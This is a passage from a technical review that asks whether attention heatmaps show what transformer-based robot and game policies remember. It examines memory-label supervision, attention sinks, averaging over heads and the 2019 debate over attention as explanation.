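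The claim about generalisation may still be right. Shah, Li and colleagues note in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* that a policy trained on recorded demonstrations may attend to past information that merely correlates with the expert's actions, and that such correlations often fail to hold at test time. They guide their own robot policy by also training it to answer questions about what happened earlier. Labels for the relevant steps could plausibly protect a policy in a similar way. Supporting this for Mystery Path would require heatmaps from that task, and preferably evidence that the vanilla policy's extra attention causes its extra failures.

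### Why the labels might help

Yue and colleagues' success rates show that adding the memory loss changes what the network learns. With the loss, every run on Mortar Mayhem got past both plateaus in under 50 epochs, while the one successful vanilla run took about 400 epochs longer. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to easier optimisation and say the causes of the plateaus are not fully understood.

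A study of much smaller networks offers a possible explanation. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a transformer with one layer and one head to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. Each output depends on at most two inputs, so the ideal attention pattern is known. As in Mortar Mayhem, the loss stayed on a plateau before it suddenly dropped. The share of attention on the correct cells rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and part of that rise happened while the loss was still almost flat.

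They then multiplied the attention weights on the correct cells by 10 from the start of training, which made the network learn faster. Multiplying them by 0.2 or 0.5 made it learn more slowly. They also gave a new network the attention parameters and embeddings from a trained one and trained only the remaining layers. The plateau disappeared, but it remained when they supplied the trained feedforward layer instead, so the bottleneck in this setting was learning where to attend.

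If the same holds for Mortar Mayhem, the memory loss helps because it supplies the part that is slow to learn. In that case, the partial pattern in the vanilla transformer could be progress towards a solution the run had not yet reached. Judging a map by eye can miss such progress: Gopalani and Hu found no readable pattern in the map before the loss dropped, even though their score was already rising.

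The comparison has limits. Gopalani and Hu's main experiments use a simplified attention without the softmax, though they report similar results with it. Their network also trained on new examples at every step, whereas Yue and colleagues' networks trained on the same 4,000 demonstrations hundreds of times. Finally, a shorter plateau shows that good attention early on helps training, but not which head the finished policy depends on.

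Pleines and colleagues had a related difficulty with reinforcement learning. Their transformer outperformed a recurrent network on the original Memory Gym tasks only when they added a loss for reconstructing the observations. An extra training signal can apparently make memory easier to learn even if it doesn't specify what to recall.

### Evidence from the other experiments

Yue and colleagues varied the task, the supervised layer and the quality of the labels. The results give indirect evidence of how the attention pattern relates to success. They published no learned attention maps for any of these experiments, so it is unknown whether the supervised heads matched their targets.

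The memory loss significantly raised success on four of the six tasks, but made almost no difference on Counting (6.5% against 6%). Both rates are close to what guessing would achieve. If each of 20 rooms has a 30% chance of being a query room, a policy that picks one of two doors at random in each query room would pass them all in about 4% of episodes (0.85²⁰). The labels did help the network past a plateau in predicting the expert's actions. One explanation for the low success rate is that a head attends to the right rooms but loses the parity when it averages over them. The head may also have failed to learn the pattern, and a heatmap would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

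On Mortar Mayhem, supervising a single head in the last layer gave an average of 39.9 ± 52.1%, against 100 ± 0.1% for a middle layer. The last-layer average again combines two groups of runs. Two runs near 100% and three near 0% would produce this mean and spread. The failures may occur because the command is retrieved so late that little of the network can still act on it. To obey "left", the policy has to combine the command with the direction it is facing and decide whether to turn or move, but only one feedforward block and the output layer follow the last attention layer.

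If the three failed runs had perfect maps, they would be direct evidence that a matching head doesn't guarantee success. But they may equally have failed to learn the pattern. Some might also have been slow, since they had only 300 epochs and the successful vanilla run needed more. Supervising both heads in the last layer brought success back up to 99.9 ± 0.1%, so labels can work there. On Hallway, by contrast, supervising one head in the last layer did better than supervising both (99.1 ± 1.7% versus 89.4 ± 22.5%). Differences like these are hard to interpret with five runs per condition.

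In another experiment, Yue and colleagues moved the recalled step in every pair by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 5 steps, success on Mortar Mayhem was still 100%, even though a new command appears every 4 steps and many of the pairs must therefore have pointed to the wrong command.

We can estimate how many from the timetable. For the table, we assume that the original label refers to the middle of the three images showing a command, and that the displacement is rounded to whole steps.

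| Standard deviation (steps) | Labels still on the right command | Labels on the command just before | Labels on the command just after | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 1% | 1% | 99.2 ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 55% | 10% | 10% | 99.7 ± 0.5 |
| 5 | 24% | 17% | 17% | 100 ± 0.1 |
| 10 | 12% | 11% | 11% | 79.3 ± 38.2 |
| 20 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 21.2 ± 42 |

At a standard deviation of 5, about three quarters of the labels miss the right command, but that command is still the most common target. At 20, its neighbours are almost equally common, so the labels barely indicate which command to recall. The success rate then falls to the vanilla transformer's level, which is again consistent with one successful run in five. The labels seem to help as long as they favour the right command on average.

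This has a consequence for the heatmap. Suppose the displaced label falls on step j with probability p_j, and the head can't predict the displacement. The expected memory loss for the row is then

$$\sum_j \big[-p_j\log A_j-(1-p_j)\log(1-A_j)\big]$$

Each term is smallest when A_j equals p_j. The p_j probabilities sum to 1, so a softmax row can match them, and the head does best by copying the distribution of the errors. With a standard deviation of 5, its attention would be spread over many steps, with a weight of at most 0.08 on any one step, which would be barely visible on a scale from 0 to 1.

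If the heads did learn this, policies with 100% success would fail a heatmap check against the correct expert matrix. The policies could still be reading the right command from the smeared attention, or another head could be retrieving it precisely. The network may also have memorised the errors in the 4,000 demonstrations, or the behavioural cloning loss may have sharpened the pattern. Maps from these runs would be more informative than the published ones, because in these runs the training target differs from the useful pattern.

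Moving both the decision step and the recalled step lowers success far more than moving the recalled step alone. With a standard deviation of 2 on both, success was 20 ± 42.6%, compared with 99.7% when only the recalled step moved. Label errors about when the policy needs a command are therefore much more harmful than errors about where the command appeared.

On Mortar Mayhem, labelling 400 of the 4,000 demonstrations was enough for 100% success. Mean success was 80.3 ± 41.3% with 40 labelled and 23 ± 41.2% with 4. Yue and colleagues write that their method outperforms the vanilla transformer even with 0.1% of demonstrations labelled. That fits Hallway, where their method reached 79.7% success against the vanilla transformer's 42%, although the intervals are wide. On Mortar Mayhem, the difference between 23% and the vanilla transformer's 20.8% is negligible.

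The vanilla transformer also reached 100% on Mortar Mayhem with 16,000 demonstrations. Yue and colleagues divide this by the 400 labelled demonstrations and conclude that labelling one demonstration is worth 40 additional ones. But their method also needed 4,000 demonstrations, so the labels saved 12,000, or 30 for each labelled demonstration. At their measured times, that makes labelling about 12 times as efficient as collecting more data, rather than the 16 times they report.

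For the heatmap check, these larger vanilla runs matter more than the savings. They solved the task without any labels, so they must have learned to remember all ten commands from the expert's actions alone. If a heatmap from one of these runs matched the expert matrix, that would be evidence that behavioural cloning can discover the expected pattern by itself. If it didn't match, that would show that a policy can succeed without the pattern.

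## What have attention maps of other policies with memory shown?

Researchers have published attention maps for several memory tasks besides Mortar Mayhem. In most of these, nobody trained a head towards a labelled pattern, so a bright cell at the right moment shows attention that the network learned without such supervision. These maps are therefore better evidence than the supervised head's map, though how researchers chose and drew them matters a great deal.

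This use of attention maps predates transformer policies. In *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave a robot-arm policy one demonstration of a block-stacking task and had it build the same towers from a new starting layout. Their recurrent network has attention heads that look up steps of the demonstration, so it retrieves information from the demonstrator's episode rather than its own. For a task with ten blocks and six stacking operations, one head's map had roughly six bright regions. Duan and colleagues concluded that the policy had learned to divide the demonstration into stages and attend only to the key frames.

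They had also expected the policy to attend to two blocks in the current scene at a time, the one to pick up and the one to put it on, but the maps mostly showed attention to one. Their explanation, that the gripper only ever aims at one block, is sensible, but they came up with it after seeing the maps. Anyone strictly checking for the two-block pattern would have rejected a policy that worked.

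Esslinger and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent in grid worlds where a coloured beacon shows which of two flags to reach. In one episode, the agent passes a yellow flag, carries on until it finds a red beacon, and then heads for the red flag. At every step after seeing the beacon, the agent attends strongly to that observation. In an episode in a smaller grid, the agent's goal is the blue flag, but near the end it sees only the green one. It then attends to the blue beacon and to its first observation, which showed both flags, and backs up towards the blue flag.

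A stripe like the one below the beacon could be an attention sink, but it would also be expected in this task, because the network estimates the value of each action at every step, and those values depend on the beacon's colour once the agent has seen it. A version with no position encodings solved the larger grid at least as often (85.5% of episodes against 75.2%), so a network can find the beacon by its content. Esslinger and colleagues concluded that their agent had learned which observations matter, but noted that researchers still dispute whether attention is useful as an explanation.

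### Robot policies that attend to the expected moment

In *Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot lifts a cube from one of four coloured bins. The bins then change colour, and after a two-second pause the robot must put the cube in the bin that now has the original bin's colour. The policy can look up the last 120 steps (12 seconds) through a separate attention module. A gate trained on a comparison of policies with and without memory keeps this module off 73% of the time.

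When the robot places the cube at step 80, the highest attention weight is on step 48, when it first saw the colours. Gao and colleagues concluded that the model identifies key frames without explicit supervision.

They anticipated the objection that the bright cell might be an attention sink. The bins get their colours only after the robot approaches the cube, so the cue never appears at the start of the episode. This rules out a head that always attends to the first position, but a head that always attends about 32 steps back could still produce the same cell if the episodes have similar timing.

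Another of their experiments makes that less likely. They inserted a random wait of 5 to 600 seconds between the two colour schemes and trained a second policy on this version. It succeeded in 99% of episodes, which it could not have done by looking back a fixed distance. They include no attention map for this policy, so the result establishes that the architecture can find the cue after an unpredictable delay, but not how the plotted policy found it.

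Their other map comes from a task in which the robot has six tries at pushing a cube with unknown friction into a target area. On the fourth try, attention focuses on the outcomes of the second try, which went too far, and the third, which fell short. This fits the scripted expert's method of narrowing down the right speed based on whether earlier pushes went too far or fell short.

However, the policy's history in this task covers 240 steps, or about two complete tries, so the second and third were the only complete tries it could attend to. The map does show that attention concentrates on how those tries ended and not on, say, the robot's return to its starting position.

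*NativeMEM* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) gave the robot policy π0.5 a memory by compressing each past camera image into a single token. In the paper's attention maps, each row is a moment when the policy predicts actions, and each column is a stored image. In a task where the robot has to press three buttons in a given order, the bright cells are in the columns for the moments when it pressed them. In another, the robot moves a block from its pad to the centre and later has to return it, and attention concentrates on the moment when it lifted the block. Wang and colleagues concluded that the policy attends to task-relevant moments and doesn't simply favour the most recent ones.

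They also plotted which parts of an image go into the policy's memory token, and found mostly the block and its pad. This helps show what information the attended moment carries, which most attention maps don't show.

The effects of shortening the history were consistent with the block map. When the policy had only the last 2, 4 or 6 seconds available, success at returning the block fell from 100% to 18%. On the button task, success fell from 94% to 26%, 69% and 80%, respectively. But in a harder version, where all the buttons have the same colour, success was 87% with two seconds of history and 88% with the full history. A map from that version would be a useful test, because if it also had bright cells at much older button presses, the policy would be attending to moments it hardly needs.

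These maps are also limited because they only have columns for memories. They leave out any attention to the current images, which alone take up 768 tokens with three cameras. A row shows how the policy divides its attention among its memories, but it could look the same whether the memories received 60% of the attention or 2%.

### What HALO retrieves

HALO, the robot policy by Shah and colleagues, makes a hard selection. Its memory holds up to 3,840 entries, each an encoded camera image or past action. At each decision, the policy scores every entry against the current query, keeps the set I of the eight best and applies the softmax to those alone:

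$$c = \sum_{i \in I} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{s_j}}\, v_i$$

Here s_i is the score of entry i and v_i is its value vector. Every other entry gets a weight of exactly zero, so a short list of retrieved frames and actions can replace a heatmap.

The questions about the past that HALO also learns to answer come from language models, which turn each demonstration into a text summary and ask, for example, where the olive oil bottle was in frame 58. The policy trains on the questions and the expert's actions together, using the same retrieval layers for both:

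$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VQA}}$$

The first term is the behavioural cloning loss, the second is the loss on the answers, and λ is 0.1 or 1. The loss on the answers resembles the memory loss of Yue and colleagues, which uses memory dependency pairs to specify where to recall from. HALO's questions specify what to recall, but many also refer to a frame that the policy has to find to answer. Unlike a pair, a question doesn't link the frame to a particular decision.

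| Simulated task | Standard transformer (% success) | HALO without questions (% success) | HALO (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an object seen earlier | 26 | 42 | 64 |
| Return an object to its container | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Store a given number of objects | 12 | 17 | 26 |
| Heat a stove for a set time | 27 | 37 | 40 |
| Average | 22 | 31 | 41 |

Shah and colleagues put the benefit of the questions at 7 percentage points in their introduction and 10 in their results, while the four task scores give an average difference of 9. With 50 test episodes per task, each difference has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, so only the gain on the first task is clearly larger than the noise. On that task, a policy trained on the questions first and the actions afterwards scored just 44%, which suggests that the policy has to learn both at once. On real robots, HALO succeeded in 55% of episodes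 and the standard transformer in 36%, but that comparison did not include HALO trained without the questions.

HALO's retrieved frames are more surprising than the other robots' attention maps. When HALO fetches the olive oil, it retrieves views of the bottle and of places where the bottle is often found but isn't this time. When it returns an object, it retrieves past actions that may indicate the original container, along with frames that show how far the task has progressed. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that learned retrieval finds information that hand-written rules would miss.

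They may well be right about the empty views. As they describe the task, the bottle starts on either the left or the right of the counter, so seeing the empty side reveals its location just as well as seeing the bottle does. An expert matrix that marked only the frames with the bottle would count retrievals of the empty views as errors.

A more mundane explanation is that the policy must always retrieve eight entries, even when fewer are useful, so some are filler. Reducing the number to four lowered success from 52% to 40%, which suggests that some of the extra entries help. But success was 33% with 16 entries and 44% with 24, so the results are too erratic to settle the question.

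Shah and colleagues also published maps in the style of Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which image regions most affect an output. HALO's map highlights the bottle, while the standard transformer's highlights an irrelevant roll of tissue. Shah and colleagues credit the questions with reducing such spurious correlations. But the standard transformer also lacks HALO's selection of eight entries, so either difference could explain the improvement. A map from HALO trained without questions would separate the two, and Shah and colleagues had already trained that policy to measure its success rate.

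### Comparing attention with a monkey's gaze

In the studies so far, the researchers judged which moments mattered. Lin, Li and Yang (2024), in *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game*, had an independent measurement, eye-tracking recordings of two monkeys playing Pac-Man. They trained a transformer with two layers of two heads to predict which way a monkey would turn at each junction, without giving it the eye data, and it was right 88% of the time. Its input is only two game frames, so the attention map shows where on the board it attends but can't reveal any long-term memory.

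To get one map from the whole network, Lin and colleagues used attention rollout, which combines the layers. To account for the input that each layer adds back in, rollout treats the layer as half attention and half copying, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\left(\tfrac12 A_2+\tfrac12 I\right)\left(\tfrac12 A_1+\tfrac12 I\right)=\tfrac14\left(A_2A_1+A_2+A_1+I\right)$$

A₁ and A₂ are the attention matrices of the two layers, each summed over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, which represents copying. The product A₂A₁ captures information that reaches the output through an intermediate position. A policy with memory might need this term if it passes the cue from step to step. In the Pac-Man network the term was negligible, so the map is in effect the sum of all four heads.

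The researchers divided the board into 224 patches and ranked them by attention. On average, higher-ranked patches were closer to the monkey's gaze, with a rank correlation of 0.9995. The correlation is this high partly because it was computed on averages over many game states. For single game states, the researchers report only that the correlations are shifted significantly above zero.

The match was also worse when they shuffled the attention scores among the patches, even if only among patches containing game objects. The second control matters because a monkey and a network could match simply by both attending more to objects than to empty corridors.

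Lin and colleagues then asked ten people to mark the tiles most relevant to the coming decision in 100 game states. The people largely agreed, but their choices predicted the monkeys' gaze less well than the same number of tiles picked by attention. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because people had to judge relevance, which isn't quite the same as where a monkey looks. Their instructions also steered them away from marking Pac-Man himself, so the researchers added his tile to their answers.

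Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about expert matrices, which are also a person's judgement of what is relevant. Here, a network trained only on the expert's choices was a better guide to where the expert looked than such judgements were. A comparison with gaze, like one with an expert matrix, can only show that the network agrees with the expert.

### Choosing, averaging and hiding

The six studies differ in how much they disclose about their maps.

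| Study | Examples shown | Heads and layers | Small weights | Pattern predicted in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | One stacking task | One head of each type, with all heads in the appendix | No cut-off reported | Stages in outline; two blocks at a time, which the maps contradicted |
| Esslinger and colleagues | Three episodes | Not named | Below 0.2 removed in two of the three maps | Not stated |
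| Gao and colleagues | One episode in each of two tasks | Not named | No cut-off reported; grey marks steps with the gate off | Implied by the delayed colours |
| Shah and colleagues | Two decisions | Not named | All but eight entries have zero weight | No, described afterwards |
| Wang and colleagues | Two tasks | Not named | No cut-off reported | Not stated |
| Lin and colleagues | Selected game states, plus scores over 35 sessions | All heads and layers combined, then the first-layer heads separately | No cut-off reported | Yes, a resemblance to gaze |

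In every study, the researchers chose which examples to show, and only Lin and colleagues support theirs with a score over many episodes. The choice of head also matters. Esslinger and colleagues' network has two layers of eight heads, so a search through its 16 maps could easily turn up one bright cell by chance. Their maps show a stripe through every later row, which is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to appear by chance.

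The episodes that the papers describe in detail also tend to be successes. Esslinger and colleagues' agent failed about a quarter of the time in the larger grid, and HALO failed to fetch the object in 36% of simulated episodes. Maps from those failures would be informative, because if the agent attended to the beacon just as strongly before walking to the wrong flag, that attention couldn't be what separates success from failure.

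Averaging over heads can hide a pattern or create one. The table shows the last row of the attention map for each of four hypothetical heads in the five-step corridor, where even attention would give each step a weight of 0.20.

| Attention at step 5 | Step 1 (cue) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | **0.40** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Head B | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
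| Average of A and B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Head C | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Head D | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | **0.50** |
| Average of C and D | **0.40** | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Head A gives the cue twice the weight it would get if attention were spread evenly, but the average of heads A and B is flat. Heads C and D each attend most to a step other than the cue, yet the cue gets the most weight in their average. Averaging over more heads can hide more. With eight heads, one could put all its weight on the cue and the average could still be flat, provided the other seven mostly attended to other steps.

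In the first layer of the Pac-Man network, one head attends mainly to Pac-Man, and the other attends to pellets, fruit and scared ghosts roughly in proportion to the juice they earn. The combined map blends these patterns into a general picture of what is interesting on the board. Lin and colleagues found the difference between the heads only when they examined each one separately.

Attention maps of robot policies can average over more than just heads. In Wang and colleagues' policy, a snapshot in memory has one token per camera, and the policy predicts 50 future actions at once, so a single cell may combine many attention weights. In Gao and colleagues' policy, a stretch of eight steps in the history consists of one image and eight actions, so a bright cell for that stretch doesn't by itself show whether the policy attended to the image or the actions.

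Hiding small weights makes attention look more concentrated than it is. Esslinger and colleagues removed weights below 0.2 to make two of their maps easier to read. Their agent remembers up to 50 observations, so equal attention across a full row would give each observation a weight of 0.02, and even a weight nine times that would be hidden. Since each row sums to 1, at most five of its cells can remain visible. If the beacon got 0.22 and four other observations got 0.19 each, the plot would show only the beacon, although the other four together received more than three times as much attention.

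The cut-off distorts early rows in the opposite way. In the first five rows, evenly spread attention gives every cell at least 0.2, so all of them stay visible even if the head has no preference. By the twentieth row, the same even spread would leave the row blank. The third map, from the smaller grid, has no stated cut-off, and it is the one where Esslinger and colleagues point out a second recalled observation besides the beacon.

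## Does a high attention weight mean that the remembered moment affected the action?

A high weight on the cue doesn't establish that the cue affected the action. The head's output at step i is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where A_ij is the attention weight and v_j is the value vector of step j. The map plots only the A_ij, so it contains nothing about the value vectors or about what the rest of the network does with the output.

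Suppose that, in the corridor example, a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the sign at step 1 and 0.2 on the doors at step 5. If the sign's value vector has length 0.1 and the doors' has length 2, the sign contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the doors contribute one of length 0.4. The doors' contribution is five times as long, even though the sign's cell is brighter in the heatmap.

A short contribution can still decide the action, though. The doors look the same whether the sign was red or blue, so their 0.4 is the same in both cases. With equal weights in the two episodes, the outputs differ by

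$$o_{\text{red}} - o_{\text{blue}} = A_{51}\,(v_{\text{red}} - v_{\text{blue}})$$

If the two signs have opposite value vectors of length 0.1, this difference has length 0.16, and later layers could amplify it. If both signs had the same value vector of length 2, the sign would contribute 1.6 and the output would say nothing about its colour. (A head could also convey the colour through its weights, by attending to the sign only when it is red.)

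### Later layers and mixed positions

The head's contribution may not affect the action, even if it is long and distinctive. The head adds its output to the vector at the decision step, and later layers multiply the result by their own matrices. If those matrices map the colour's direction to zero, both signs lead to the same action.

More attention on the right place therefore needn't change behaviour. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one experiment, they took attention away from image patches that attract it regardless of the question and spread it over the rest of the image. Attention on the relevant object rose by up to 2.6 times in one model and two to three times in another, but accuracy stayed flat in both. The models may already have extracted everything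 they could from the object.

Above the first layer, a column also no longer represents a single moment. With a causal mask, the vector at step j can hold information from any step up to j, so only the first position stays unmixed at every depth. In the corridor, where the sign appears at step 1, attention to that step is attention to the sign in any layer. On Mortar Mayhem, the column for the tenth command could hold information about all ten commands by the second layer, so a bright cell there doesn't necessarily mean that the head retrieved the tenth.

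Mixing can also hide recall. If the sign's colour reaches step 5 through step 4, neither layer's map has a bright cell at row 5, column 1.

### Attention sinks

An attention head must assign its attention somewhere even when it has nothing to retrieve. Many networks learn to assign it to an attention sink, a token whose key matches almost any query and whose value vector is very short, so attending to it adds little to the head's output. In the six models Zhang and colleagues tested that contain a Qwen3 or Mistral language model, the sink was the first token, which received between 49% and 77% of the question's attention.

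They mainly study sinks within the image. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times its even share of the attention and lay outside the queried object. Seven of their ten models had strong sinks. The table gives the sinks' share of the attention within the image, the length of their contribution relative to the layer's full attention output, and the cosine between the full output and the output without the sinks. A cosine of 1 means removing the sinks doesn't change the output's direction.

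| Model | Share of in-image attention | Relative contribution | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, which use full attention (every layer can attend to the whole prompt), sinks received 0.29 to 0.77 of the attention within the image but contributed only 0.03 to 0.16 of the length of the head's output vector. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the attention figure covers only the image, while the output also includes what the head retrieves from text. But the sinks' value vectors were also less than a tenth as long as the median image token's, and that comparison doesn't involve text.

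Zhang and colleagues then stopped the sinks from attracting attention by editing their keys. In the four full-attention models, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, but the attention maps changed much more. Before the edit, the most-attended image token never lay on the queried object, and afterwards it did in 16% to 72% of images.

The Gemma-4 models have equally bright sinks, but theirs dominate the output. Their relative contribution can exceed 1 because other contributions partly cancel it. Most Gemma-4 layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens, which excludes the usual sink at the start of the text. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, 37% to 49% of the question's attention in these layers moved to the text before the image. The smaller image was also coarser, so the window may not be the only cause of the shift.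 Still, the same kind of bright spot had almost no effect on the output in one group of models and was essential in the other, and the heatmap alone could not have shown the difference.

A sink can also cancel part of what other tokens contribute. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the value vector of the first token, which is the sink, points slightly away from the rest. Its cosine with other tokens' value vectors averaged about −0.2, whereas those vectors had cosines of about +0.2 with one another. Many small attention weights on similar vectors add up to a drift in one direction, and the sink cancels some of it. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the sink's value vector to zero, the model's text predictions got steadily worse.

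They also found that the head's output was shortest when the sink had less than all of the attention. They explain this with the approximation

$$\|o\|^2 \approx \alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2$$

where α is the sink's weight, s is the length of its value vector, κ is the typical length of the others, and γ is the average dot product between the sink's vector and the others. This supports active opposition less than it seems to. At α = 1 the slope is 2(s² − γ), so the output is shortest at some α below 1 whenever γ is less than s². That includes γ = 0, where the sink is merely perpendicular to the other tokens. The measured cosines are better evidence.

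Removing a sink was therefore harmful in only one of the two studies, but they removed sinks in different ways. In the image models, the freed attention went back to the text sink, whose value vector points in a similar direction. Cunningham and Cirone erased the text sink's value vector and put nothing in its place.

In Yue and colleagues' Hallway task, the cue is in the first column. Brightness there could mean that the policy is recalling the object, or that the column is a sink that adds either almost nothing or the same vector in every episode. Ignoring the brightest column could remove the evidence of recall, because in the three image models without strong sinks, 25% to 86% of the tokens above the 100-fold threshold lay on the queried object. Changing what the policy needs to recall is more informative. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each question with a generic prompt, the set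 of sinks stayed almost the same.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about the link between attention and predictions in 2019, mostly over text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used models in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions (a BiLSTM), one attention layer takes a weighted average of its vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. They reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

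Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by how much removing each word changed the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With a BiLSTM encoder, the average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks and classes. With an encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the low correlations, because each of its vectors can contain information from every word, while the heatmap assigns each vector's weight to a single word.

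They then shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing anything else. Many predictions barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. For one negative film review, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification). In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

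Jain and Wallace's main exception was a task in which the model had to recognise patients with diabetes from hospital records. For positive cases, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They attribute this to a few words that were strong evidence of diabetes and that nothing else in the record could replace.

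In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked more narrowly whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They tested topic and review classifiers, including some that attend to whole sentences, by setting selected weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and checking whether the predicted class changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases it didn't change the predicted class.

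They next removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. For 10 of 16 models whose encoders mix information between neighbouring words or across whole texts, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the texts. The fraction of items that had to be removed was largest when a recurrent encoder had spread information across the text, smaller when the encoder combined only nearby words, and much smaller when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked items about as well as gradients did, and sometimes better.

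Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights from the input, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding an alternative explanation doesn't prove the original one wrong.

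Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. They replaced learned attention with uniform weights to see whether the task needed attention at all. They retrained the model with eight random seeds to measure how much attention normally varies, and found that it varied a lot for negative diabetes cases. They trained an adversarial model to imitate the original model's predictions with different attention weights. Finally, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately, to see whether the weights were useful outside the model they came from.

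The table gives scores from three of these tests on hospital records (diabetes and anaemia), short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDb). The divergence from the original attention can be at most 0.69. All other rows are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and can be at most 1.

| Test | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
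| Uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial model | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| Its divergence from the original attention | 0.409 | 0.481 | 0.514 | 0.405 |
| Simple network, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
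| Simple network, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Uniform attention lowered the score by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped them because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the remaining tasks, the adversarial models predicted as well as the originals with substantially different attention, which supports part of Jain and Wallace's case. But the models' attention couldn't move as far from the original as the separately chosen weights had, and adversarial weights guided the simple network poorly on three of the four tasks. The weights in that last test came from more extreme adversaries than those in the third row, so the contrast is somewhat exaggerated. On diabetes, the more extreme adversary itself scored only 0.690.

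The two sides' results are compatible. The adversarial models show that this architecture can reach the same predictions with different attention, so a model's predictions don't determine its attention map. The simple network shows that the original weights identify informative words, but being informative is a property of the text and doesn't establish that the original model relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

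Later work also challenged the correlation results. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of importance measures in 2021, so a mismatch between attention and one of them doesn't necessarily mean that attention is wrong. The review describes the dispute as still open.

### What carries over to recalling one event

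None of the three 2019 papers tested a transformer with several layers and heads, but mixing should matter there too. A first-layer head in a policy attends to vectors that each come from one observation or action, so it resembles the models without a recurrent encoder, where attention did comparatively well. Higher layers are more like the recurrent models, because the vectors they attend to can already mix information from several observations and actions.

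The diabetes result is also encouraging for memory checks. A film review usually has many words that indicate its sentiment, so shifting attention among them changes little. The corridor has only one sign, so if the policy can get the sign's colour only through one first-layer head, moving that head's attention to the bare corridor must remove the information. Mortar Mayhem constrains attention less, because attention can move among the three images of a command without losing the information.

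Having only one relevant event doesn't guarantee that attention weights reflect influence. Jain and Wallace also used a set of simple stories in which one fact answers each question. Their BiLSTM answered every question correctly, but its attention correlated with gradients at only 0.23 on average. With the encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation was 0.66, although those models were markedly worse at answering the questions.

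One of the stories, now a common illustration, consists of the sentences "John travelled to the garden" and "Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model originally attended to "garden" in Sandra's sentence. When Jain and Wallace moved its attention to "garden" in John's, the answer hardly changed. The word is the same in both places, though Chaszczewicz describes the new target as irrelevant to the question. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already pointed out that the adversarial weights in the question-answering examples select another copy of the correct word. In the corridor, attending to a second red sign would likewise lead to the right door. A fair test has to move attention to a moment that would give a different answer.

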